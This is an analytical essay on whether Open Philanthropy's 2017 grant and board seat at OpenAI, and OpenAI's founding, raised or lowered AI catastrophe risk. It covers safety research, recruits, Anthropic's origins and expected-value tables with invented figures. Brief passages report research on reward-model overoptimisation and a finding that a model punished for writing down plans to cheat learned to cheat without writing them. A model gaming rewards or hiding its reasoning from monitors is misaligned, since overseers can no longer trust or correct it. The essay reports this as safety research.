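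Another participant in the same discussion remembered "Ajeya", presumably Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to positive changes and that she did not regret the decision. A non-disclosure agreement prevented her from saying what the changes were. This account is second-hand, and Cotra worked for the funder, but it is the only specific claim of undisclosed achievements. If it is accurate, the public record understates what Karnofsky did, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. The changes could range from a safety team that OpenAI would not otherwise have hired to a few more meetings about policy.

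The trial did not reveal what Karnofsky had argued for in 2018, because Musk's lawyers were interested in Altman's honesty and had little reason to ask. Karnofsky, who had overseen OpenAI's safety decisions as an outsider, now works for its competitor Anthropic. He joined in January 2025 to help write the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, Fortune (2025) reported.

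## Legitimacy, recruits and research

The grant gave Open Philanthropy a voice inside OpenAI and publicly linked the two organisations, which could change how others saw each of them. Legitimacy here means the approval, recruits and good name that one party gains from its association with another, and either party can benefit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected safety research to gain, because it thought leading laboratories would raise the "general profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk and offer better careers to people who wanted to do it. Critics say OpenAI gained more, because researchers known for worrying about AI made it look like a responsible employer and then helped it build products.

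Safety research and OpenAI could both have gained, but the evidence for each would differ. If safety research gained, it should have become more respectable in places independent of OpenAI, such as universities and rival laboratories, and OpenAI should have given it staff and computers even when it had no commercial use. If OpenAI gained, it should have attracted people who would otherwise have stayed away, many of them should have ended up working on products, and those who knew the laboratory best should have been slow to criticise it. The timing of these changes also matters, because neither the founding nor the grant can have caused a change that came before it.

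### A respectable subject

Safety research was gaining respect before OpenAI existed. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Musk gave $10 million for grants.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June 2016. Its six authors, led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, turned a vague worry into problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could test. They imagined a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. The robot might also need more human feedback than anyone has time to give, try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or bring behaviour it learned in an office into a factory where that behaviour is dangerous.

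"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did a lot for the field's standing, but it is weak evidence for either founding OpenAI or making the grant. Of the six people who wrote it, only John Schulman was at OpenAI, while Amodei and Olah were at Google. It also appeared nine months before the grant.

The evidence from DeepMind is better. A commenter on Ngo's *What just happened?* worked in DeepMind's communications and policy group from 2018. When researchers were asked about existential risk, the commenter says, the group's staff advised them to call the idea science-fiction alarmism and steer the conversation towards health or climate. Changing this took months of argument inside the company, mostly with middle managers who did not expect AGI soon. The commenter partly credits the later improvement to safety researchers who joined DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving, who came from OpenAI. So at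 least one of OpenAI's safety researchers helped make the subject respectable at a rival, although the commenter also credits people with no OpenAI background and a general shift in opinion.

In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another of Ngo's commenters argues that without people like them running laboratories, anyone who raised this worry with a senator would have looked like an outsider. That credibility is a real benefit, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, also signed the statement, and neither owed his reputation to OpenAI.

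The field has also grown. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, or growth of roughly 40 per cent a year. The number of technical researchers grew more slowly, from about 300 to 600. Much of this growth came after the release of ChatGPT, which made the risks of AI a public subject. OpenAI can claim some credit for that, but releasing ChatGPT is also the kind of thing its critics most object to. The whole field is still small compared with OpenAI, which employs several thousand people.

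### What OpenAI's safety researchers found

OpenAI funded research with no obvious commercial use. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei asked how much two arguing AI systems could help a human judge who can do only a limited amount of checking. Without a debate, she can settle any question whose answer has a short proof, a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, she can in principle settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which almost certainly includes much harder questions, such as who wins a complicated board game if both sides play perfectly.

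They also tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59 per cent of the time. When two AI debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one defending the true answer and the other a false one, the program's accuracy rose to 89 per cent. Choosing pixels is very different from arguing in words, so the experiment shows only that the mechanism can work.

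In Christiano's own proposal, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to copies of a model. Researchers train a new model to imitate the combined answer, then repeat the process with copies of the new model. Ngo broadly agrees with Yudkowsky's objection that this hides the difficult part in the way the copies interact. Ngo considers debate the only proposal of this kind with substantive theoretical results, though none has yet struck him as a significant insight. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research of this sort, and says neither went well.

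Other researchers measured how RLHF fails when answers are selected too strongly for a high reward score. In 2022 Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each request, and a small reward model chose the answer it scored highest. As *n* increased, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score followed the curve *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.1 for *β*, the score peaks at *d* = 5 and is back where it started at *d* = 10.

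Yudkowsky, who seldom praises the laboratories, praised an earlier OpenAI paper on summarising text because its researchers realised that their method would fail under too much optimisation and measured how much it could withstand. He called this "unprecedented back then". But a member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team who worked on the same problem wrote under *What just happened?* that they no longer believed this work would help with alignment, and were confident only that it had not made AI more capable.

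Olah moved to OpenAI and led a team that studied image-recognition networks neuron by neuron. The team found, for example, neurons that respond to curves, and traced how later neurons combine simpler features to detect cars. This work helped start mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a network performs. Ngo, otherwise a severe critic, values it highly.

These results are real contributions, and OpenAI published them for anyone to use. Some of the same people might have produced them at Google or a university, as Olah's earlier career suggests. OpenAI's particular advantage was access to models that few outsiders could study.

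### A fifth of the computing

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. A defender of Open Philanthropy's grant wrote soon afterwards that the grant appeared to have succeeded.

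The promise covered only a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by 2023, so it was smaller than it sounded. The computing used for the largest training runs was growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If OpenAI's total grew as fast, it would be about 311 times as large after four years (4.2⁴), and the promised amount would be less than 0.1 per cent of it.

The team's main result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), addressed a problem that has no present-day equivalent: how people could supervise an AI that understands more than they do. Collin Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of the people. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of them wrong, and measured

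(score of GPT-4 with the weak teacher − score of the weak teacher) ÷ (score of GPT-4 with correct answers − score of the weak teacher).

A result of 0 means GPT-4 learned only to copy its teacher, and 1 means the bad teaching did no harm. The result reached almost 0.8 on a set of language tasks when the researchers encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers. It was only about 0.1 when they trained reward models for ChatGPT. The second result is more worrying because laboratories use reward models to train assistants.

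Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been short of computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI never provided the promised 20 per cent and repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI could gain legitimacy from a promise without keeping it. It received praise and applications as soon as it made the promise, but keeping it would have taken the following four years. Safety research at OpenAI did continue. In 2025, for instance, its researchers showed that when they punished a model for writing down plans to cheat, it sometimes learned to cheat without writing them down. But the company had broken its most specific safety promise, and had lost little except the people who believed it.

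The grant deserves little credit for Superalignment and little blame for its end. Open Philanthropy's commitment had expired three years before the team formed. Of the team's two leaders, Sutskever was a founder of OpenAI and Leike had come from DeepMind in 2021.

### The people who joined for safety

In 2023 one defender of the grant argued that its money hardly mattered compared with the work of effective altruists at OpenAI. The defender guessed that people with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, but admitted that most others would give a lower estimate. The defender still thought it was probably good that these people worked there, because of their influence and safety research, and doubted that most of them had joined because of the grant.

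The dates support that doubt, since Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI before Open Philanthropy announced the grant. The grant may have reassured people who came later, but nobody seems to have surveyed them. Ngo, who joined in 2021, says a large part of his motive was to be close to power.

The recruits' later record is also mixed, since they helped to build ChatGPT and to create some of the outside scrutiny that laboratories face. Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders cared about alignment and worked on WebGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Saunders later moved to the Superalignment team, resigned, and in September 2024 told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not ready for the systems it was trying to build. Hilton left for the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. Its evaluation team tested GPT-4 before release and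 later became METR.

In 2022, while still at OpenAI, Hilton published a partial defence of the company, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He confirmed some unflattering impressions, including that most of its researchers worked on making AI more capable and that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk. But he rejected claims that OpenAI did no alignment research that could apply to more capable systems, that it was purely a profit-making company, that its leaders dismissed existential risk and that it was unaware of the danger of a race.

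Hilton disclosed that Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of the essay. One reader compared the essay to the tobacco company Philip Morris talking about a "smoke-free future". Another thought this unfair to Hilton but agreed that the essay had a similar effect. The main weakness of his defence is that it concerns what OpenAI's leaders knew and believed, and the same leaders released ChatGPT three months later while fully aware of the danger of a race.

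By 2024 some people wanted to stop sending recruits to OpenAI. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers, listed OpenAI jobs on its website. Open Philanthropy has long funded 80,000 Hours. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve "free resources" from effective altruists. He also opposed listing jobs at Anthropic, though he thought that case less clear.

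The head of the job board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing existential risks. But he said the board listed jobs in which readers could work on an important problem or gain useful experience, and that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. After the resignations in May, he had restricted the OpenAI listings to direct work on safety and information security, which protects models from theft.

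Critics answered that readers who trusted 80,000 Hours would take a listing as an endorsement, whatever its staff intended. At least one AI safety recruiter considered boycotting 80,000 Hours unless it added warnings. A defender said OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better to fill them with people who cared about safety.

That defence works for a job that OpenAI would otherwise fill with someone equally good. It is weaker for safety jobs, because few people can do them and those who join OpenAI are lost to independent groups. Restricting the listings addressed the risk that readers would end up on product teams, but not the benefit to OpenAI's reputation. But the argument came seven years after the grant, when OpenAI had no trouble hiring, so the listings probably mattered more to job-seekers than to the company.

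### Reluctance to criticise

Ngo reports that before ChatGPT, hardly anyone who worried about AI risk publicly discussed the harm OpenAI might be doing, apart from Scott Alexander, Ben Hoffman and the researcher Adam Shimi. When he reread Shimi's post in 2026, he found that he had strongly downvoted it at the time. He thinks he was afraid that criticism would alienate OpenAI. He also looked for criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time working there and found only praise for its safety team. Ngo adds that he and most of his colleagues did no better.

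Open Philanthropy also aimed to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since Karnofsky could not persuade people he had offended. One drawback of buying influence is that a funder that needs access has a reason to keep its doubts private, and others may then mistake its silence for approval.

Silence can have more ordinary causes, though. Few people criticise their employer in public. OpenAI also required departing staff to promise never to disparage it, or they would lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement in May 2024, after the press reported it. Criticism then increased, which suggests that the contracts had suppressed some of it. But they can't explain why people outside the company were quiet. They also can't explain why Raemon still thought it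 necessary to publish without consulting anyone involved, because he had found private discussion of such things "more paralyzing than helpful".

### Whether "alignment research" still means anything

In *What just happened?*, Ngo mainly argues that the laboratories broadened the phrase "alignment research" until it no longer excluded anything. Many researchers had once shared a plan to advance alignment faster than capability. Theoretical work on the hardest parts of alignment clearly fitted that plan. At OpenAI, Christiano worked on RLHF to prepare for such work, and Amodei pushed for larger models so that people like Christiano would have something worth studying. Each step was supported by an argument, but by the end researchers could describe building the most capable models in the world as alignment research.

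Ngo finds the clearest example at Anthropic, whose first paper, in 2021, described an attempt to train a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. Anthropic presented this as a direct attack on the alignment problem. Ngo objects that the company had no existing assistant to fix and was inventing one to have something to align, and that this assistant was a predecessor of Claude, its main product. He thinks "harmless" added another purpose, protecting a company from embarrassment, since the early examples of harm were mostly offensive remarks.

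By Ngo's reasoning, the grant was even further from alignment itself. Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI to gain a board seat, which Karnofsky could use to encourage its leaders to do research that might help. If each of these three steps had a 60 per cent chance of working (an invented figure), all three would work about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). But OpenAI would have the money and the association with Open Philanthropy whether or not they worked.

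Ngo argues that people who repeatedly produce the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with power, and that a community that fails to hold them to account should not be trusted either. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His argument drew many replies, several from people likely to be well informed.

Sam Marks of Anthropic says he would have made most of Christiano's choices himself, so he would have to change his career if they had made things worse. But he thinks Ngo has not shown that they did, because Ngo counts the harm and assumes the benefits were close to nothing. Marks points out that things could be worse, since today's models mostly refrain from the damage they could do and people can read much of their reasoning. Ngo accepts that much has gone better than expected but suspects that this was mostly luck. Neither offers a way to tell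 luck from good work, which would be hard to do without knowing what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

Another commenter, Lukas, makes the same point, arguing that the people Ngo criticises never said acceleration was harmless, only that other benefits could outweigh the harm, so a critic has to compare the two. Ngo answers that nobody can make that comparison reliably, and that the community should treat appeals to such benefits as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity. Lukas thinks this rule would exclude too many good plans. He is right, because nearly every plan to influence the future, including staying out of the laboratories, depends on guesses about what would happen otherwise.

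*Safetywashing* (2024) tried to measure the problem. It tested many models on standard tests of ability and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one general score. It then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. About half followed it closely, including tests of whether people prefer a model's answers. A laboratory can improve on those benchmarks just by making its models more capable, so they can't show that it has made progress on safety. This supports Ngo's diagnosis but suggests the milder remedy of keeping the term and asking researchers to report how closely their benchmarks correlate with general ability.

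Jan Kulveit, who leads a small alignment group in Prague, argues that incentives favour joining a lab like OpenAI, whether or not that is best for safety. In early 2023 his group saw several easy ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out intermediate steps, and chose not to publish them. Nobody gave the group credit for that, and for years it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Kokotajlo, by contrast, is admired for leaving OpenAI, and someone who had never joined would have had a smaller audience. Given these incentives, an appeal to integrity will change the behaviour of only a few people.

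The most hopeful case for recruits is that people who fear AI should be the ones who build it, and that if they all resign, only the unafraid will remain. Ngo asks how to tell whose fear guides their decisions, since anyone can say the right words. Marks, who has good reason to defend his position, also doubts that safety-minded employees now give the cause much political leverage inside a laboratory, and expects them to give it less as AI does more of the research. He thinks most people who want to help would do better at an independent evaluator, a government institute or a laboratory's safety team than in a job that speeds up the laboratory they like best.

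The replies leave Ngo's charge of insincerity unproven, but they don't change the fact that by 2026 an outsider could learn very little about a project from the label "alignment research." That is a serious loss for a strategy that depended on making the label respectable.

### Anthropic

At the end of 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei, Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and others left OpenAI, and in 2021 they started Anthropic. Most of the legitimacy that OpenAI's safety researchers had built up went with them. Dario Amodei has explained the departure as a disagreement about how seriously OpenAI's leaders took safety and whether he could trust their motives. The failed attempt to have the board remove Altman fits that account.

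Only some of OpenAI's safety researchers left for Anthropic. According to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, the main alignment team had seven members at the time of the split, and by 2022 four of them were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. Most interpretability research, which made AI safer, did stop at OpenAI because Olah's team left for Anthropic. Anthropic also gained skills that made AI more powerful, because it was joined by some of the people who knew best how to train large models, including Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper.

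This is why people can count the same event as a benefit or a harm. It was a benefit if these people would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI under leaders they distrusted, or if Anthropic's example made competitors more careful, but a harm if these people would otherwise have worked outside the race. One commenter on Ngo's essay guesses that about 90 per cent of Anthropic's people work on capability, and thinks the same talent could have staffed many independent groups like METR. Ngo complains that Amodei helped to start the race while at OpenAI and now gives it as a reason for Anthropic to take part.

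Even Anthropic's restraint can be seen as good or bad for safety, because a laboratory that hopes to do good through influence loses some of that influence each time it holds back. A reader of *What just happened?* pointed out that if the company had released Claude before ChatGPT instead of holding it back, his grandmother might now be using Claude, and politicians might listen to Anthropic more than to OpenAI.

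Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and is a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested. In 2025 Tallinn said the founders would have raised the money without him, perhaps on better terms, but had not wanted investors who cared mainly about profit. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He added that safety will need his money most if AI advances fast, which is also when his shares would be worth most.

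But Tallinn accepted part of the criticism. If every investor who worries about AI reasons that someone else would fund a laboratory anyway, together they end up funding it. He had also hesitated because investing would signal approval, and had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, had turned down a chance to invest because he too worried about signalling approval, and because he feared that owning shares would bias his judgement. Tallinn tried to imagine a world in which he had also declined, and did not find it obviously better. He may be right that others would have supplied the money, but his reputation is harder to replace, and he conceded that investors like him might have helped Anthropic find its first recruits, though he was unsure.

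Anthropic owes a great deal to OpenAI's founding. OpenAI brought Anthropic's founders together from Google, academic physics and journalism, let them train GPT-3, and gave them something to disagree with. Without OpenAI, Amodei might have left Google to start a company, as several Google researchers later did, but that company would probably have started later and with less experience of training large models. If OpenAI's founding deserves credit for Anthropic's interpretability research and safety policies, it is also responsible for adding a third fast-moving competitor.

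The grant had much less to do with it. Amodei was already at OpenAI, and close to Karnofsky, before Open Philanthropy made the grant, and the laboratory would have survived without the money. The board seat might have mattered more. If the directors had removed Altman when the researchers asked them to, Amodei and his colleagues might have had no reason to start their own company.

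## Adding up the effects, and what two cases say about how often interventions backfire

The effects of OpenAI's founding can be added together if they are all in the same unit, such as percentage points of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Let *A* be the harm from acceleration and *C* the harm from racing. Let *P* be the benefit of plurality, which means that several companies control the most powerful AI instead of one, and *S* the benefit of safety work. Each is the size the effect would have if nobody had taken OpenAI's place. Finally, let *u* be the chance that no equivalent laboratory would have arisen without OpenAI. Then:

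net change in risk = *u* × (*A* + *C* − *P* − *S*)

As before, a positive result means more risk. "Catastrophe" has to include a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction, because otherwise the formula would leave out much of what the founders feared.

### The founding under three sets of assumptions

Nobody has measured these quantities, so all the numbers in this table are invented. They follow the rule that each year of lost preparation adds 2 points of risk. The believer in the counterweight argument thinks OpenAI brought AGI forward by six months, and the other two think it was nine months.

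| | Believer in the counterweight argument | Critic of racing | Someone who thinks a rival was inevitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that no equivalent would have arisen (*u*) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Harm from acceleration (*A*) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harm from racing (*C*) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Benefit of plurality (*P*) | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Benefit of safety work (*S*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Net change in risk, in points** | **−1.25** | **+1.8** | **+0.15** |

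The believer and the critic reach opposite conclusions because they use different figures for the benefit of plurality. If the believer adopts the critic's figure and changes nothing else, the believer's estimate changes to harmful (0.5 × 1 = +0.5). If the critic adopts the believer's figure, the critic's estimate changes to slightly beneficial (0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3). Swapping their figures for acceleration or racing changes the size of each result but not its sign.

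These results depend on the invented numbers, but people are still likely to disagree most about plurality. The record gives some evidence of how much OpenAI sped up language models and how Google reacted to ChatGPT, but no company has had sole control of AGI, so people have to imagine how bad that would be. They may also disagree about values, since someone who thinks a dictatorship is much less bad than extinction will give plurality less weight.

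The chance that no equivalent would have arisen cannot change the sign of the total if it multiplies every effect equally. But a single chance is too crude for all four effects. Facebook and Microsoft were likely to challenge Google sooner or later, while DeepMind was slow to believe in large language models, so another company might have supplied the competition without the early progress. If the chance that nobody else would have done the same is 0.5 for acceleration and safety work but 0.2 for racing and plurality, the critic's result falls to +0.9 and the believer's becomes −0.35. If the believer puts the chance that Google would have had no other serious rival below about 0.08, the founding becomes harmful even on the believer's other assumptions, because OpenAI then gets little credit for preventing a monopoly but still brought AGI forward.

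The formula also assumes that any replacement would have been exactly like OpenAI. Karnofsky has argued that OpenAI cared more about the dangers than the company that would have taken its place. For someone who thinks a rival was inevitable, whether the founding raised or lowered the risk depends on how OpenAI compares with that rival. If there was a 90 per cent chance of a replacement, and OpenAI was safer than it by half a point, this difference lowered the risk by 0.45 points, which outweighs the 0.15 points of harm in the table. If OpenAI was more reckless than its replacement would have been, the same calculation makes the founding look worse.

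### The grant under the same assumptions

For the grant, the first factor becomes the share of OpenAI's conduct that the money and board seat changed. If that share was 1 per cent, the results are −0.025 points for the believer, +0.03 for the critic and +0.015 for the person who expected a rival anyway.

Using a single share means the grant's net effect always has the same sign as the sum in brackets. That assumes from the start that Open Philanthropy's plan, to change OpenAI's approach to safety more than its speed, could not work. Let *m* be the share of OpenAI's acceleration, racing and plurality that the grant caused, mostly through the money, and *g* the share of its safety work that the grant caused, mostly through the board seat. The net change is *m* × (*A* + *C* − *P*) − *g* × *S*.

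On the critic's figures, this is 3.5*m* − 0.5*g*, so the grant lowered the risk only if *g* was more than seven times *m*. For the person who expected a rival, the threshold is four times *m*. The believer thinks the money did good too, so approves of the grant whatever the seat achieved.

One defender of the grant imagined that it had made the AI race 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, and called this an amazingly good trade. It would also be a good trade on the critic's figures, by which 5 per cent more safety work makes up for a speed-up of about 0.7 per cent. On those figures, OpenAI brought AGI forward by nine months, so 0.7 per cent is about two days. But the defender thought the real speed-up was probably far more than 0.001 per cent. By the end of 2018 the grant had paid for nearly five months of OpenAI's spending, so it might well have sped OpenAI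 up by two days, unless it slowed the laboratory down by delaying its for-profit arm. No public document shows that Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board made the laboratory 5 per cent more focused on alignment.

### Error and bad luck

A bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, but not proof. Suppose half of all risky grants are mistakes, and 70 per cent of the mistakes turn out badly, compared with 30 per cent of the sound grants. After a bad result, the chance that a grant was a mistake rises from 50 to 70 per cent. To be more certain, anyone judging the decision has to know what the decision-makers could have foreseen.

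Nobody deciding on the grant could have foreseen the transformer or Anthropic, but Open Philanthropy knew that Karnofsky would have one vote among several and that most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable.

People had also predicted several harms in writing by the end of 2017:

- **Careless developers would set the pace.** In December 2015 Slate Star Codex warned that if everyone can use the latest designs, the most careless person will always be the first to exploit them fully.
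- **Competition would crowd out caution.** Scott Alexander had spoken to people in the field, and wrote in the same essay that careless teams were moving so fast that a careful one could hardly keep up. He thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by people who needed a risky strategy to get ahead.
- **The leader would lose its margin for safety work.** Bostrom made this argument about openness in 2016, and the race model had made a similar one about competition in 2013.
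- **OpenAI would make an arms race with DeepMind more likely.** Hoffman predicted this in April 2017 in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He added that OpenAI's published results would help other competitors, some of whom might care less about safety.
- **Alignment groups would lose money, attention and recruits.** Hoffman thought OpenAI would dominate the public image of AI safety, so that people who wanted to work on long-term problems would have trouble finding the groups that did.

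The predictions about competition have held up best. Openness mattered less than some writers feared, because OpenAI stopped sharing its most important work. Hoffman was partly wrong about recruits, because the number of people working on AI safety grew a great deal, but he was right that the laboratories would change what the public understood "AI safety" to mean. None of these writers predicted that staff and investors would defeat OpenAI's board, or that a free chatbot would start the rush.

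Alexander's essay came too late to affect the founders' decision. Open Philanthropy has less of an excuse, because its page about the grant lists his essay among its sources. Hoffman wrote after the grant, so his essay shows what a thoughtful outsider could foresee but doesn't tell us what Open Philanthropy had read.

Some of Hoffman's readers also made good replies at the time. Andrew Schreiber argued that an arms race was already under way and that OpenAI's part in it was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then won 60 games in a row against other professionals, and Schreiber expected governments and scientists in East Asia to respond. Another reader pointed out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had AI groups before OpenAI existed, so the race was not two-sided. These readers were right that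 more rivals were coming. But a careful funder in 2017 still needed to ask how much sooner those rivals would come if OpenAI did well, and Open Philanthropy published no answer.

### The dispute over blame

In 2024 Fowler, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the people responsible for the grant should lose their influence. He had three premises:

1. OpenAI was clearly not putting safety ahead of capability.
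2. This was the outcome to expect, because companies and individuals seldom turn down great profit and power.
3. Decision-makers who suffer no consequences for terrible decisions have nothing at stake.

He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be "allowed anywhere near" decisions about AI safety again, and he named Karnofsky and Christiano. When readers asked what was wrong with the grant itself, he said it had done little for OpenAI's governance, made the company look safe, drawn people to work there and paid an organisation that was trying to build AGI. He also listed other uses for $30 million, such as funding a group the size of MIRI for about ten years or saving the lives of about 1,300 children. These alternatives matter because the grant would have cost $30 million even if it had no effect on risk.

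A commenter called Buck replied that Fowler's conclusion held only if the grant was *obviously* bad when it was made, and Fowler agreed that this was his claim. Buck's best example was the board's dismissal of Altman, after which bettors thought he might well stay out. If he had, critics would be unlikely to have said that the grant had achieved little for governance. Fowler moved slightly towards Buck's view, but thought Open Philanthropy had known OpenAI much better than the average bettor. Buck's example is good evidence that the board's defeat was not certain in November 2023. It is weaker evidence about the grant, because the board would have had enough votes to dismiss Altman even without Toner.

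Wei Dai had a narrower complaint. He thought that if Open Philanthropy's aim was to influence OpenAI from inside, it had gone about it "terribly". He pointed out that when somebody asked Karnofsky in 2022 about the agreements that stopped former staff from criticising OpenAI, Karnofsky said he hadn't signed one and didn't know whether OpenAI used them. Karnofsky had left the board by then, but he could have asked people he knew at the company. Wei Dai still thought that a lifetime ban might go too far, and that Christiano deserved less of the blame because he was only a technical adviser.

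People who argued for a blameless review feared that punishment would hide the truth. One commenter quoted Google's guidance for reviewing system failures, under which engineers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for faults in the process. People in medicine and aviation developed this approach because fear of punishment leads people to conceal mistakes, which can be deadly in those fields. The commenter added that anyone who wrongly starts by assuming a moral failing will probably never discover the error.

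An opponent answered that such reviews work inside an organisation whose head can order one, and asked to whom Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable. Ebenezer Dukakis, who was defending the blameless approach, agreed that this mattered and said he would have more sympathy with a demand for an investigation or an apology. That demand is stronger because, without a published review of the grant, outsiders have neither punished anybody nor learned much.

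Joe Collman raised a different problem with punishment. People notice when a grant goes wrong, but hardly ever when a funder was too timid to make a good one. If people lose their jobs only for visible failures, funders will choose safe projects and pass over the most valuable ones. He would treat wasted money much more leniently than support for something clearly likely to do harm. This distinction is useful because the serious charge against the OpenAI grant is that it increased a danger, not that it achieved nothing.

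The same distinction complicates the defence that the grant was a reasonable gamble. One participant thought that the grant had probably done more harm than good but still seemed "great" ex ante. Karnofsky made the general case for gambling in June 2017, three months after the grant, at an event that Open Philanthropy (2017) transcribed. His examples were the Rockefeller Foundation, whose research on crops helped save over a billion people from starvation, and Katharine McCormick, who paid for work on the contraceptive pill when governments would not. He said that if the Rockefeller Foundation had had a proof in advance that its research would work, "the proof would have been wrong".

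He was right that nobody can demand proof that a very ambitious project will work. But if the crop research had failed, the foundation would mainly have lost its money, whereas a failed attempt to influence OpenAI could leave a dangerous laboratory stronger. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Karnofsky set a standard better suited to that risk. He said that a funder should try hard to understand the possible harms, though avoiding harm was not an absolute goal, and that it would be irresponsible to act on a theory that "a little bit more homework" would have shown to be wrong.

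By that standard, seeking influence was defensible, since a seat on the board of a leading laboratory might have been very valuable. Open Philanthropy's published analysis of the risk of accelerating AI was poor. It wrote that explaining its full thinking about the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult", so it may have considered the risk privately. The poor published analysis is far from the obvious blunder that Fowler requires for a lifetime ban, but it is a good reason to expect a funder to publish its estimate of the harm next time.

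Fowler first wanted "objective third parties" to re-examine the decision-makers' past choices. When a reader asked who they could be, he agreed it would be better to look for people who had predicted the problem at the time. Another participant asked where the written predictions were. Someone answered that he had argued publicly against working inside the laboratories since 2018, which was too late to help with the 2017 grant. Hoffman's essay is earlier and more specific, despite his doubts about where OpenAI's methods would lead.

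### Cluelessness

Someone might object that nobody could have judged the founding or the grant, because their effects reach too far into the future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines this worry in *Cluelessness* (2016). She imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even a small delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so different children are born, and everything they do is a further effect of stopping to help.

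These effects do not fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total after *n* independent effects is typically about √*n* units from zero. After 10,000 effects that is about 100 units, far more than the value of helping one person across a road. Greaves accepts that, as a result, nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping will turn out better than not helping.

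She thinks this is harmless in simple cases. The helper has no reason to think that stopping is more likely than walking on to lead to the birth of a tyrant, so the two possibilities deserve equal probability. They cancel in the expected value, leaving only the foreseeable effects. This argument relies on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence does not favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. For example, if someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the chance that it is red might be a half (red or not red) or one in ten (if there are ten possible colours). Greaves thinks the principle is still sound enough for cases like the old lady's.

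Complex cases are harder because the decision-maker has real reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but no clear way to weigh them against each other. The evidence isn't symmetrical, so indifference can't settle the matter. Greaves considers this kind of cluelessness a real problem, especially for effective altruists, who often choose actions for their large and uncertain effects.

Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying Cluelessness*, agrees that the problem is real and says orthodox decision theory cannot handle it. Some readers of Greaves doubt that there are two kinds of uncertainty and think complex cases involve a more severe form of ordinary uncertainty.

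OpenAI's founding looks like a complex case. Suppose a decision-maker gives a weight *w* to the critic's result of +1.8 points and the rest to the believer's result of −1.25. The expected change in risk is 1.8*w* − 1.25(1 − *w*), which is zero when *w* is about 0.41. Someone who can defend a weight of 0.6 should expect harm, and someone who can defend 0.2 should expect a benefit. Someone who finds every weight between 0.2 and 0.6 equally reasonable has no good way to decide even whether to expect harm or benefit.

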